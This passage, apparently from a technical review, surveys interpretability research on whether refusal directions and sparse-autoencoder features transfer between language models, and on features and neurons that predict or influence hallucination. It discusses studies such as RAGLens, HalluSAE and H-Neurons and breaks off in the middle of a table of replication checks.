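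Gemma was also the exception in detection. Kim and Han trained classifiers on four families and tested them on the fifth. The classifiers identified which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to 83 percent of the time for the four aligned families, but only 16 percent of the time for Gemma. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Gemma's activations still contained the information, however. In Gemma, the ten-way classifier recognised 1 percent of mathematics prompts, while a yes-or-no detector for mathematics had an AUROC of 0.97. The ten-way classifier did well in Gemma only on refusal and, to a lesser extent, science, so Gemma's activations may have been shifted as a whole relative to the other models'.

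The model was Gemma 2 9B, which Armstrong and colleagues also used. In their study, refusal transferred to every target at 97 percent or better with the added prompts. The methods may explain why the results differ. Cosines with anchors agree between two models if one set of activations is a rotated copy of the other, but not if some dimensions are also stretched. A fitted map can undo the stretching. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, maps restricted to rotation had an average $R^2$ of −0.56, compared with 0.34 for ridge regression. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that models approximately match after a rotation, but it compares vectors that steer toward particular words, not activations.

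The average of 0.79 may also overstate the agreement among the four aligned families, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise the agreement they were measuring. Several axes also contrast different kinds of text. The toxicity axis, for example, compares toxic comments with news articles, so models could agree on it by distinguishing comments from news.

To steer Mistral, they averaged the directions from the other four families and reconstructed the result in Mistral from its anchor activations. This raised the share of answers judged safe from 33 to 65 percent on harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Mistral's own direction raised it to 54 percent and a random one to 47, so disturbing the activations in any direction might explain nearly half of the gain. Steering did not help with mathematics, and at the strongest settings accuracy fell from 64 percent to 15 percent or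 less, whether the direction was carried over, Mistral's own or random.

### SAE features in different models

SAE features are harder to compare between models, because even two SAEs trained on the same model can have mostly different features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested whether the features are arranged similarly. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in another that was most often active on the same tokens. One of their measures is the correlation between the distances among features in one model and the distances among their partners in the other. If the feature for "king" is near the one for "queen" and far from the one for "Tuesday" in one model, the same should be true of their partners.

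In the middle layers, the arrangements of features were much more similar than random pairings would produce. This is evidence that the models organise features in similar ways, not that they have the same features. The choice of comparisons also favoured high scores. The method requires a shared tokenizer, so the models in each pair were closely related, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers also removed feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or had no top word in common. Removing the punctuation pairs greatly raised the scores.

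*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a way for several models to share one SAE with 32,768 features. Small adapters translate each model's activations into a shared space, where the SAE describes them using 32 features at a time. For the same text, two models' sets of active features had an overlap of about 0.6 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either), or about 24 shared features out of 32. The overlap was as high for OLMo, a model the researchers left out of the SAE's training. Much of this agreement may come from the adapters, which are meant to make the models' activations comparable.

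### Shared mechanism or shared geometry

Two models share a geometry if their activations line up after a simple transformation, and a mechanism if they also compute and use the information in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the transfer of refusal as evidence of a shared mechanism, because the carried direction changes the target model's behaviour. That is better evidence than a similarity score, but it tests only how the target's later layers respond to a direction, not how either model detects a harmful request.

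The result with added prompts is also less surprising than it looks. Ridge regression builds $W$ from the target's activations, so the carried direction is a weighted sum of them:

$$\delta W = \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the target's average activation over the fitting prompts, and each weight $w_i$ depends only on the source. If the source gives harmful prompts positive weights and harmless ones negative weights, the weights in effect act as labels, and the sum will be close to the target's own difference of means. This could work in any target that separates harmful from harmless prompts along a line, even if its computation differs from the source's.

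The 54 percent from ordinary questions is therefore stronger evidence of a shared geometry than the 102 percent. The map behind it was fitted without added harmful prompts but still transferred more than half of the effect, while random source directions transferred through the same map had no effect.

The geometry of different models may also be more similar for reading a concept than for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text and used them to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the amount by which the target model's own probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. Carried differences of means kept 44 to 93 percent of the native steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12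 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. The probes were also near the maximum AUROC, where a real loss of separation lowers the score only slightly. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes still kept the larger share in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so poor coverage of the concept texts may account for part of the steering loss.

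*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives a more direct reason not to infer a shared mechanism. Usama and Chang compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems and found that the models' activations were most alike on problems where their reasoning failed. The similarity collapsed once the models began to write their answers, and the shared information had little causal effect on the answers. To show that two models share a refusal mechanism, researchers would have to trace which components compute the direction in each model and how later layers use it. Armstrong and colleagues transferred only single directions and did not test the circuits that produce them.

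## Features for known and unknown entities, and hallucination

The transfer of refusal directions does not explain why a model refuses in the first place. Researchers have a partial explanation for questions of fact, which also accounts for some hallucinations, or false or unsupported claims that a model states as fact. They propose that models use separate processes to recognise a name and to recall facts about it, and that a model makes something up when it recognises the name but lacks the facts.

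SAE features for recognizing entities affect whether Gemma, Llama and Claude models answer or decline. Several hallucination detectors also use SAE features, but most of the evidence shows only that these features predict errors.

### Finding the recognition features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for recognition features in Gemma 2. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

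The researchers then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown entities than on known ones:

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 80 percent of unknown entities and 5 percent of known ones has an unknown-entity score of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known-entity features. To find features that worked for every kind of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. If one feature scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.2 on cities, and another scored 0.6 on all four, they would choose the second. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

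The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature is active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, unknown-entity features were active more often and known-entity features less often. These songs are a useful check because the original labels depend on which facts the researchers asked about.

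### One question, step by step

Wilson Brown is a made-up basketball player. When someone asks the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about him, it declines to answer. The experiments suggest the following steps for a question such as "When was the player Wilson Brown born?":

1. In the early layers, attention gathers information about the whole name onto its last token, "Brown".
2. In the middle layers, the unknown-entity feature is active on that token.
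3. In later layers, certain attention heads (separate units within the attention step) normally copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. They pay less attention to unknown names than to known ones.
4. The model says that it lacks the information.

Ferrando and colleagues tested these links by steering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced the fact-copying heads' attention to a name, even a known one. Strengthening the known-entity feature increased that attention and caused Gemma to generate a made-up answer about Wilson Brown.

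The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost all of them. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The vectors they added were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so they also steered with ten random SAE features at the same strengths as a control. When they removed the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that Gemma normally relies on it to refuse.

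The SAEs were trained on the base model, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat model Google made from it. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used a recognition signal the base model already had.

Steering did not make Gemma more accurate. Without steering, Gemma answered that Leo Barnhorst, an American basketball player, was born in Berlin. Moderately strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline to answer, but strengthening the feature further made it describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. Strengthening the feature also made Gemma decline a question about a famous player. Steering this way would therefore reduce false answers mainly by making the model answer fewer questions.

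The recognition features therefore causally affect whether Gemma answers, and strengthening one can produce a hallucination. It is less clear how many of Gemma's ordinary hallucinations start when a known-entity feature activates by mistake. The same team found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B after selecting new features in each model.

For ordinary errors, Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features whose activity just before an answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In general text, it is active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". They used this feature only to predict errors, so whether it helps cause them is unknown. They found a similar separation in Gemma 2 9B.

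### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) explains more fully how recognizing an entity can lead to an ordinary hallucination. The researchers traced chains of active features from prompt to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found that the model refuses by default because its "can't answer" features are active unless features for known entities suppress them.

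When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan, the recognition features suppress the refusal and Claude answers. If the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the refusal, so Claude declines. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, is familiar enough to activate the recognition features, which suppress the refusal even if Claude doesn't know the fact requested. Claude might then respond to a request for one of Karpathy's papers with the title of somebody else's. TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, an interview with one of the researchers, likewise attributes hallucinations to separate circuits for recognition and recall.

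According to the research notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, Anthropic checked its findings by suppressing and injecting features, so the evidence is causal. However, the tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts, according to the same notes. We also can't tell from detailed studies of a few names what share of Claude's hallucinations arise this way, and outsiders can't repeat the work, as with Claude 3 Sonnet.

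The Gemma results support the general idea but don't match the details. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, even though ablating the unknown-entity direction showed that they could fall much further. If refusal in Gemma were a default that recognition switches off, strengthening the feature should have reduced refusals greatly. Gemma may rely more on an active signal that a name is unknown. Or it may spread recognition over many features, so that strengthening one has little effect.

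### RAGLens: answers that go beyond their sources

Many companies reduce hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and the model bases its answer on them. Models still add details that the documents don't contain. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector for such additions. RAGLens checks only whether the documents support an answer, so it counts a true statement as a hallucination if the documents don't support it.

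RAGLens runs the question, the documents and the answer through a model and computes the SAE features for each token of the answer. For each feature it keeps the highest activation anywhere in the answer. It then measures how much this number $z$ reveals about the human label $\ell$ (hallucinated or faithful), using mutual information:

$$I(z;\ell) = \sum_{z,\ell} p(z,\ell)\,\log_2\frac{p(z,\ell)}{p(z)\,p(\ell)}$$

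Suppose 50 of 100 answers contain hallucinations, and a feature is active in 40 of those and in 10 of the 50 faithful answers. The mutual information is 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if the feature were equally common in both groups and 1 if it separated them perfectly. A feature active mainly in faithful answers can score just as high. In practice, the researchers sorted activations into 50 ranges instead of just "active" and "inactive", and kept the 1,000 features with the highest scores.

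The last step is a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(z_j)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of a hallucination. If $\beta_0$ is −1, one feature contributes 1.8, and another contributes −0.3, then the total is 0.5 and $p$ is 62 percent. Because the contributions are added together, a user can see which features led to a warning and which words activated them.

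The main tests used two collections of human-labeled answers by Llama 2 models. RAGTruth covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data, and Dolly pairs each question with an accurate document. The table gives AUROC, including that of the best earlier method for each test.

| Answers | RAGLens | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.841 | 0.746 |
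| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.850 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.842 |

RAGLens scored highest in every comparison, though only narrowly in the last row. The SAE may contribute little to that lead. When the researchers replaced only the SAE features with raw activation values, performance was about the same, provided the detector used many values. The SAE features did better when the detector could use only a few, so their main advantage is that they capture the signal in fewer numbers, which people can inspect.

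The detector also depends on its training data. With Llama 2 7B, a version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.533 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth covers three tasks and AggreFact covers only summarization, which probably explains the difference. RAGLens outperformed models that judged the answers in words, but it had the advantage of labelled training examples, as the Beaglehole detectors did.

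### A feature that predicts errors and may prevent them

One RAGLens feature in Llama 3.1 8B predicts unsupported numbers and dates. It is active on "of" in "at the age of" when the source gives no age. If it caused the error, suppressing it should help. Xiong and colleagues found the reverse:

| Feature value | "at the age of ..." | "scheduled to be released in ..." |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 2016 |
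| 0 | 25 | the future |
| 20 | an unspecified age | an unspecified time frame |

The source supported neither a specific age nor a release date. Strengthening the feature removed the invented number, which suggests that the feature is more like a warning of hallucination than a cause. High activity could therefore be used to detect hallucination, but ablating the feature might increase it. This evidence comes from only two prompts, and Xiong and colleagues did not compare the results with steering along control features. Some other RAGLens features become active only after the invented word has appeared, too late to prevent it.

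Another feature for unsupported numbers does seem to respond to the source. Llama had written that candy reaches the "soft ball" stage at 245–250°F, but the source gave that temperature for the "firm ball" stage. When the researchers edited the source to agree with the answer, the feature's activity on those numbers dropped, so the feature is not just detecting numbers.

To correct errors, the researchers prompted Llama 2 7B to revise its answers, warning it that they contained hallucinations. Human raters found hallucinations in 32 of 45 original answers. The number fell to 28 after a general warning and to 25 when the warning also listed the suspect phrases. GPT-4o's ratings of 450 answers showed a smaller improvement, from 37.8 to 34.2 percent. A warning that listed random phrases would have been a useful control.

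RAGLens features do not carry over from one model to another, but Xiong and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on other Llama models and on Qwen3. Detectors based on these models could also evaluate answers written by other models.

### HalluSAE: number and entity errors

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to connect individual features to particular kinds of factual error in Gemma 2 9B. They used 1,800 answers from HaluEval, half of them hallucinated, and balanced the errors between wrong numbers and wrong entities.

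They first looked for the layers where hallucinated and correct answers diverge. At each layer, they measured the squared distance between an answer's SAE features and the average for correct answers. The gap between the two groups was close to zero up to layer 22, then rose about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. They compare this to a phase transition in physics. However, doubling every feature's activity would quadruple the squared distances, so part of the rise may reflect larger activations in later layers.

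Within those layers, they ranked features by how much each one favoured the wrong answer over the correct one:

$$C_i = s_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its direction, and $u$ is the part of the model's final matrix that scores a given token. If a feature has strength 2, and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the wrong token's score and subtracts 0.1 from the correct token's score, then $C_i$ is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. The detector is a linear classifier that uses the 100 features with the highest average scores. Chen and colleagues trained it on HaluEval and also tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives AUROC.

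| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope, a small neural network on activations | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy, which compares ten sampled answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |

HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope shrinks from 0.085 to 0.015 on the unfamiliar questions. The exact lead is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 0.840 instead of 0.804 for the TriviaQA test.

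One feature was most active on answers that wrongly gave the year 1993, and another on numbers that were off by a similar amount, such as dates four years too late. A third was most active on answers that swapped one scientist for another, such as Tesla for Edison, and a fourth on swaps between celebrities, such as Tolkien for Rowling. For three of the four, all ten of the most strongly activating examples were hallucinations. The researchers picked these features partly because their strongest examples were all or nearly all hallucinations, so the four examples show that such features exist but not that they are typical.

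Chen and colleagues describe the features as causes of hallucination, but they report no steering or ablation experiments. The score $C_i$ treats each feature as if it went straight to the final matrix, but a feature at layer 23 of a 42-layer model still passes through many layers that could cancel or reverse its effect. HalluSAE's features predict errors, but nobody has shown that they cause them. The researchers tested only Gemma 2 9B, which they list as a limitation.

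### Predicting hallucination from the input

RAGLens analyzes an existing answer. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tried to predict hallucinations from the model's activations on the source text, before the model wrote anything.

The researchers first shuffled the words of a text, which raised the average number of active SAE features in Pythia 160M by up to 81, with the largest increase at layer 9. A vision model showed the same pattern with scrambled images. They suggest that a model uses familiar concepts to impose structure on unclear input, and that this leads to hallucination.

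To look for a link with hallucination, the researchers had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 ordinary articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers then predicted the score from each SAE feature's highest activation on the article, using a linear method called partial least squares. Features from layer 11 explained 27 percent of the variation in scores for new articles and predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73 percent accuracy. Features from layer 18 did no better than chance.

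That is useful information to have before the model writes a word, but it is far from enough to identify most bad summaries. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On TriviaQA, the best AUROC was 0.71, slightly above the 0.69 from a method that compares the wording of several answers. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the best AUROC was 0.54, below the 0.66 from the wording comparison.

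To test causation, the researchers also set the ten most predictive features to zero while Gemma read the articles behind the worst quarter of summaries. The average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. But they had selected these 252 summaries for their high scores, so almost any disturbance that changed the summaries would probably have lowered the average. Ablating ten random features would show how much of the drop comes from this selection, but the paper doesn't describe such a control.

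The scoring also didn't separate invented facts from other faults. One of the summaries that improved most had originally contained only a vague lesson about staying positive and left out the boy's illness described in the article, so invented facts were not its main problem.

The evidence is therefore reasonable for prediction but weak for causation. The increase in active features appeared in two models, one for text and one for images, but the link to hallucination comes only from Gemma 2B. The articles were ordinary text, so the experiment also doesn't show that unclear input caused the hallucinations.

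### Training on unknown facts

Training can also change how well a model recalls what it has already learned. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions. They made seven training sets of equal size for each model, with the share of facts unknown to the original model ranging from 0 to 100 percent. More unknown facts led to more wrong answers on new questions, especially after longer training. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination because the models had not been trained to decline to answer.

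They then searched for SAE features that changed steadily across the seven versions of a model, such as one with average activations of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4. To rule out trends that depended on a few questions, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only features that were among the most changed in every resample. A similar search over training time found many of the same features.

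Finally, they steered the worst version of each model with one feature at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the questions they used to choose the features and steering strengths.

| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | The latter, with the best feature steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
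| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

A single feature recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the lost accuracy, and the gains were almost as large on separate test questions. Features without a trend had little effect or made the model worse. The version trained on known facts also got between 72 and 87 percent of the recovered answers right. This suggests that some facts were still in the model but had become harder to retrieve, which fits the idea that recognition and recall can fail separately.

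This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than HalluSAE or *From Noise to Narrative* provides, and steering corrected some errors. But it doesn't show that changes in these features caused the original forgetting. Llama's best feature became less active as the share of unknown facts rose, yet reducing its activity further improved accuracy. The most effective steering also moved activations well past their levels in the version trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

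Many of the gains came from questions about countries and capitals, and one of Llama's best features responds to geographic locations. Steering may therefore help partly by making the model more likely to answer with the right kind of place. Checking whether steering also makes the model name wrong countries more often would help distinguish this effect from better recall. The procedure worked in all three models, though the researchers selected new features for each.

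## Hallucination neurons and the attempts to replicate them

Finding SAE features requires training a second network, but some researchers have instead looked for signs of hallucination in a model's own neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that a set of fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's feed-forward neurons can predict whether it is hallucinating, that these neurons influence the model's behaviour, and that they arise in pretraining, the initial training on general text. Later studies confirm that neurons can predict wrong answers, at least on questions similar to those the detector was trained on. However, these studies offer little evidence that the selected neurons are the only ones that can do so, or that silencing them makes a model more accurate.

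### From answers to neurons

A model's MLP (also called a feed-forward network) turns the activation it reads into a longer list of numbers. Each entry in that list is a feed-forward neuron, and each has its own fixed vector. The MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's value, adds the results and writes the sum to the residual stream. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in all.

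To collect clear cases, Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, repeating each question ten times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. This removed lucky guesses and other questions that the model answered inconsistently. GPT-4o then marked the words that stated the fact, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

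For each word, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output:

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|m\|}$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ adds, and $m$ is the MLP's whole output. If $m$ has length 5 and $v_j$ has length 0.5, the score is 0.1. Contributions can cancel, so the scores are not shares of a total. If two neurons add (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0) and their scores are 3 and 2. The score is also unsigned, so pushing along a direction and pushing against it count the same.

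CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", a name that fits only its original use. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) skipped weak neurons to save computation and used the ratio to measure how much of the output was lost when they skipped a whole group. In Llama 2 7B, skipping about 70 percent of neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered performance by only about 1 percent. Gao and colleagues applied the same ratio to one neuron at a time.

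They averaged each neuron's score over the marked words, and separately over the rest of the response. Only the marked words of wrong answers counted as positive examples. A neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a bad response, is therefore little help to the classifier. (The paper's formula for the labels has them the wrong way round, but the text is clear.) The classifier minimises

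$$-\sum_i \log p_i + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the correct label of example $i$, and $w_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$. The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons.

The researchers chose $\lambda$ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA performance helps avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. It also means that the selection depended partly on the effect of suppressing the neurons.

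### What Gao and colleagues found

The table gives detection accuracy in percent. The number after each slash is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the same number of random neurons. Every classifier was trained only on TriviaQA. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Share of neurons selected | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
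|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

H-neurons outperformed random neurons in every comparison except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where they did worse than chance. The transfer from trivia to biomedicine is impressive for so few neurons, about 35 in Gemma and nine in Llama 3.1 8B. But nine random neurons are a weak baseline. The comparison shows that selection helps when a classifier can use only a few neurons, but not whether the other 99.9 percent carry the same information.

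To test the H-neurons' influence on model behavior, the researchers multiplied the neurons' values by factors from 0 to 3. They measured "over-compliance" rather than how often the models got facts wrong. Over-compliance included accepting a false premise, believing a misleading passage, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and helping with harmful requests. It generally rose with the factor, though not smoothly. In Gemma 3 4B, giving in to objections rose and then fell.

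The scaling results are weaker evidence than the detection results because the paper reports no comparison with scaling random neurons. One of the four tests is also debatable because it counts answering from a false supplied passage as over-compliance, whereas RAGLens counts an answer as faithful if the supplied documents support it. Gao and colleagues write that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control".

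To test the claim about pretraining, they applied each chat model's classifier to the corresponding base model. The classifiers still predicted wrong answers better than chance in all six models. In most of the models, chat training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of typical neurons. The predictive signal therefore existed before chat training, as did the entity-recognition features in Gemma. The experiment can't show when in pretraining the signal appeared or what caused it.

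### Two nearly identical neurons

An L1 penalty is poor at identifying which neurons matter when several carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B always have identical scores, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on their shared signal. It could use weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The L1 penalty is 2 in all three cases, so it favours none of them. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 4, 4 and 2, so it favours equal weights. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves this difference for identical inputs. It also notes that with a group of highly correlated inputs, L1 tends to keep one and "does not care which one is selected".

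With nearly identical neurons, a single example can settle the choice. Here are their scores on four hallucinated answers:

| Answer | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 5.00 | 4.88 |

Suppose both neurons average 1 on correct answers. If the penalty is strong enough to leave only one neuron, the classifier keeps A, which has the larger gap between its averages for the two groups. Without answer 3, A averages 4.67 and B averages 4.83, so the classifier keeps B. In both cases, the discarded neuron predicts almost as well.

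The method is also part of the reason the list of neurons is short. Zou and Hastie point out that in linear regression, L1 can't select more inputs than there are training examples. Gao and colleagues had about 4,000 examples for the 348,160 neurons in Gemma, so a similar limit would keep the list to at most about 1 percent of neurons, however widely the information was spread across the model.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely the hallucination signal is spread across neurons in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of medical questions. The tests examined one layer at a time, either just before the model began its answer or just after. In Llama's best layer, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.863, and one that used 500 random neurons had 0.859. Choosing neurons carefully helped mainly when the detector could use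 fewer than about 50. The paper's own L1 classifier kept 3,046 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

The result for Llama is more convincing than those for the medical models. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, was wrong on 74 percent of questions from US medical licensing exams but only 5 percent of those in an automatically generated set. Based on their counts, ranking Meditron's answers only by which dataset the question came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77, while their detector achieved 0.796. Random neurons may match selected ones for Meditron because almost any neurons can be used to distinguish an exam question from a question about a research paper. For Llama, the dataset alone would give only about 0.67, so its detector must also use some information about individual answers.

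### Six subject areas

Gao and colleagues tested their detectors only on questions with short factual answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors in six subject areas and tested each one in all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over the models.

| Area | Task | Detector from the same area | Detectors from the other five |
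|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Pick a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Label a sentence's sentiment | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice school questions | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Judge whether an action is wrong | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Judge whether code has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.515 |

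Detectors averaged 0.783 in their own subject area and 0.563 in others. They transferred best between law and science, at about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons, and that each subject area needs its own detector.

But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, which is broader than the word's usual meaning. A model that mislabels the sentiment of a sentence has misjudged a text it was given without inventing anything, and the "correct" label is itself an annotator's opinion. A wrong judgment about a piece of code is at least a false statement, but it comes from faulty analysis rather than a made-up fact. Only the trivia questions, and perhaps some of the science ones, resemble the cases that H-neurons were meant to explain.

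On tasks with two or three possible answers, a detector can predict errors without any information about whether the model is making something up. If a model calls nearly every sentence "positive", its errors are the negative and neutral sentences, so a detector can predict them from sentiment alone. We would expect such a detector to fail on trivia. This problem could also explain some scores far below 0.5, such as the 0.210 that a detector trained on code scored on moral questions for one model. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest instead that the same neurons predict errors in one area and correct answers in the other. The 0.210 score comes from only 66 test questions. Comparing detectors separately for each correct answer would help decide between the two explanations.

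Vaddi and Vaddi's replication is also loose in other ways. They left out the division by the MLP's output and expanded CETT differently, as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits". Their scores are also unstable. Llama's detector for financial sentiment has an AUROC of 0.890 in the transfer test but 0.662 in a separate robustness check.

Whether a detector transfers may depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. All four of Vankadaru and colleagues' datasets are medical, but two contain exam questions and two contain questions about research papers. Llama's detectors scored 0.76 and 0.82 between the two exam sets, and 0.71 and 0.90 between the two research sets. They scored only 0.54 to 0.59 from research questions to exams, but 0.61 to 0.86 from exams to research questions. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found an even narrower limit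 for invented references in computer science. Its probes detected errors in a reference's title, authors, year, venue or identifier with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but a probe for one of these parts scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on another.

### Five checks on Gemma and MedGemma

The closest replication so far is *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues. They repeated the method on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, and trained a separate detector for each dataset. Gemma's detectors had an AUROC of 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open, which contains questions people had typed into a search engine. MedGemma's were slightly lower on all three. Each detector used two to nine neurons.

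Cavus and colleagues say these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison mixes two measures. Their TriviaQA figure of 0.311 is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figure of 0.149 is the accuracy with H-neurons minus the accuracy with random neurons. They also say the original figures come from a different model family, but all three match those for Gemma 3 4B. A fairer comparison uses the accuracy of detectors trained on TriviaQA in both studies. Cavus and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and hallucinated answers. This equals ordinary accuracy when a test has equal numbers of both, as the original study's tests do.

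| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

Detection therefore replicates, with one result better than the original and two worse. But Cavus and colleagues labelled a refusal as an incorrect answer, so a model that said "I don't know" ten times would count as hallucinating. The original study excluded refusals. Some of the detectors' success in the replication may therefore come from recognising refusals.

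The researchers also propose five checks for any claim that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour. The third column lists the results that are warning signs.

| Check | Question | Warning sign | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
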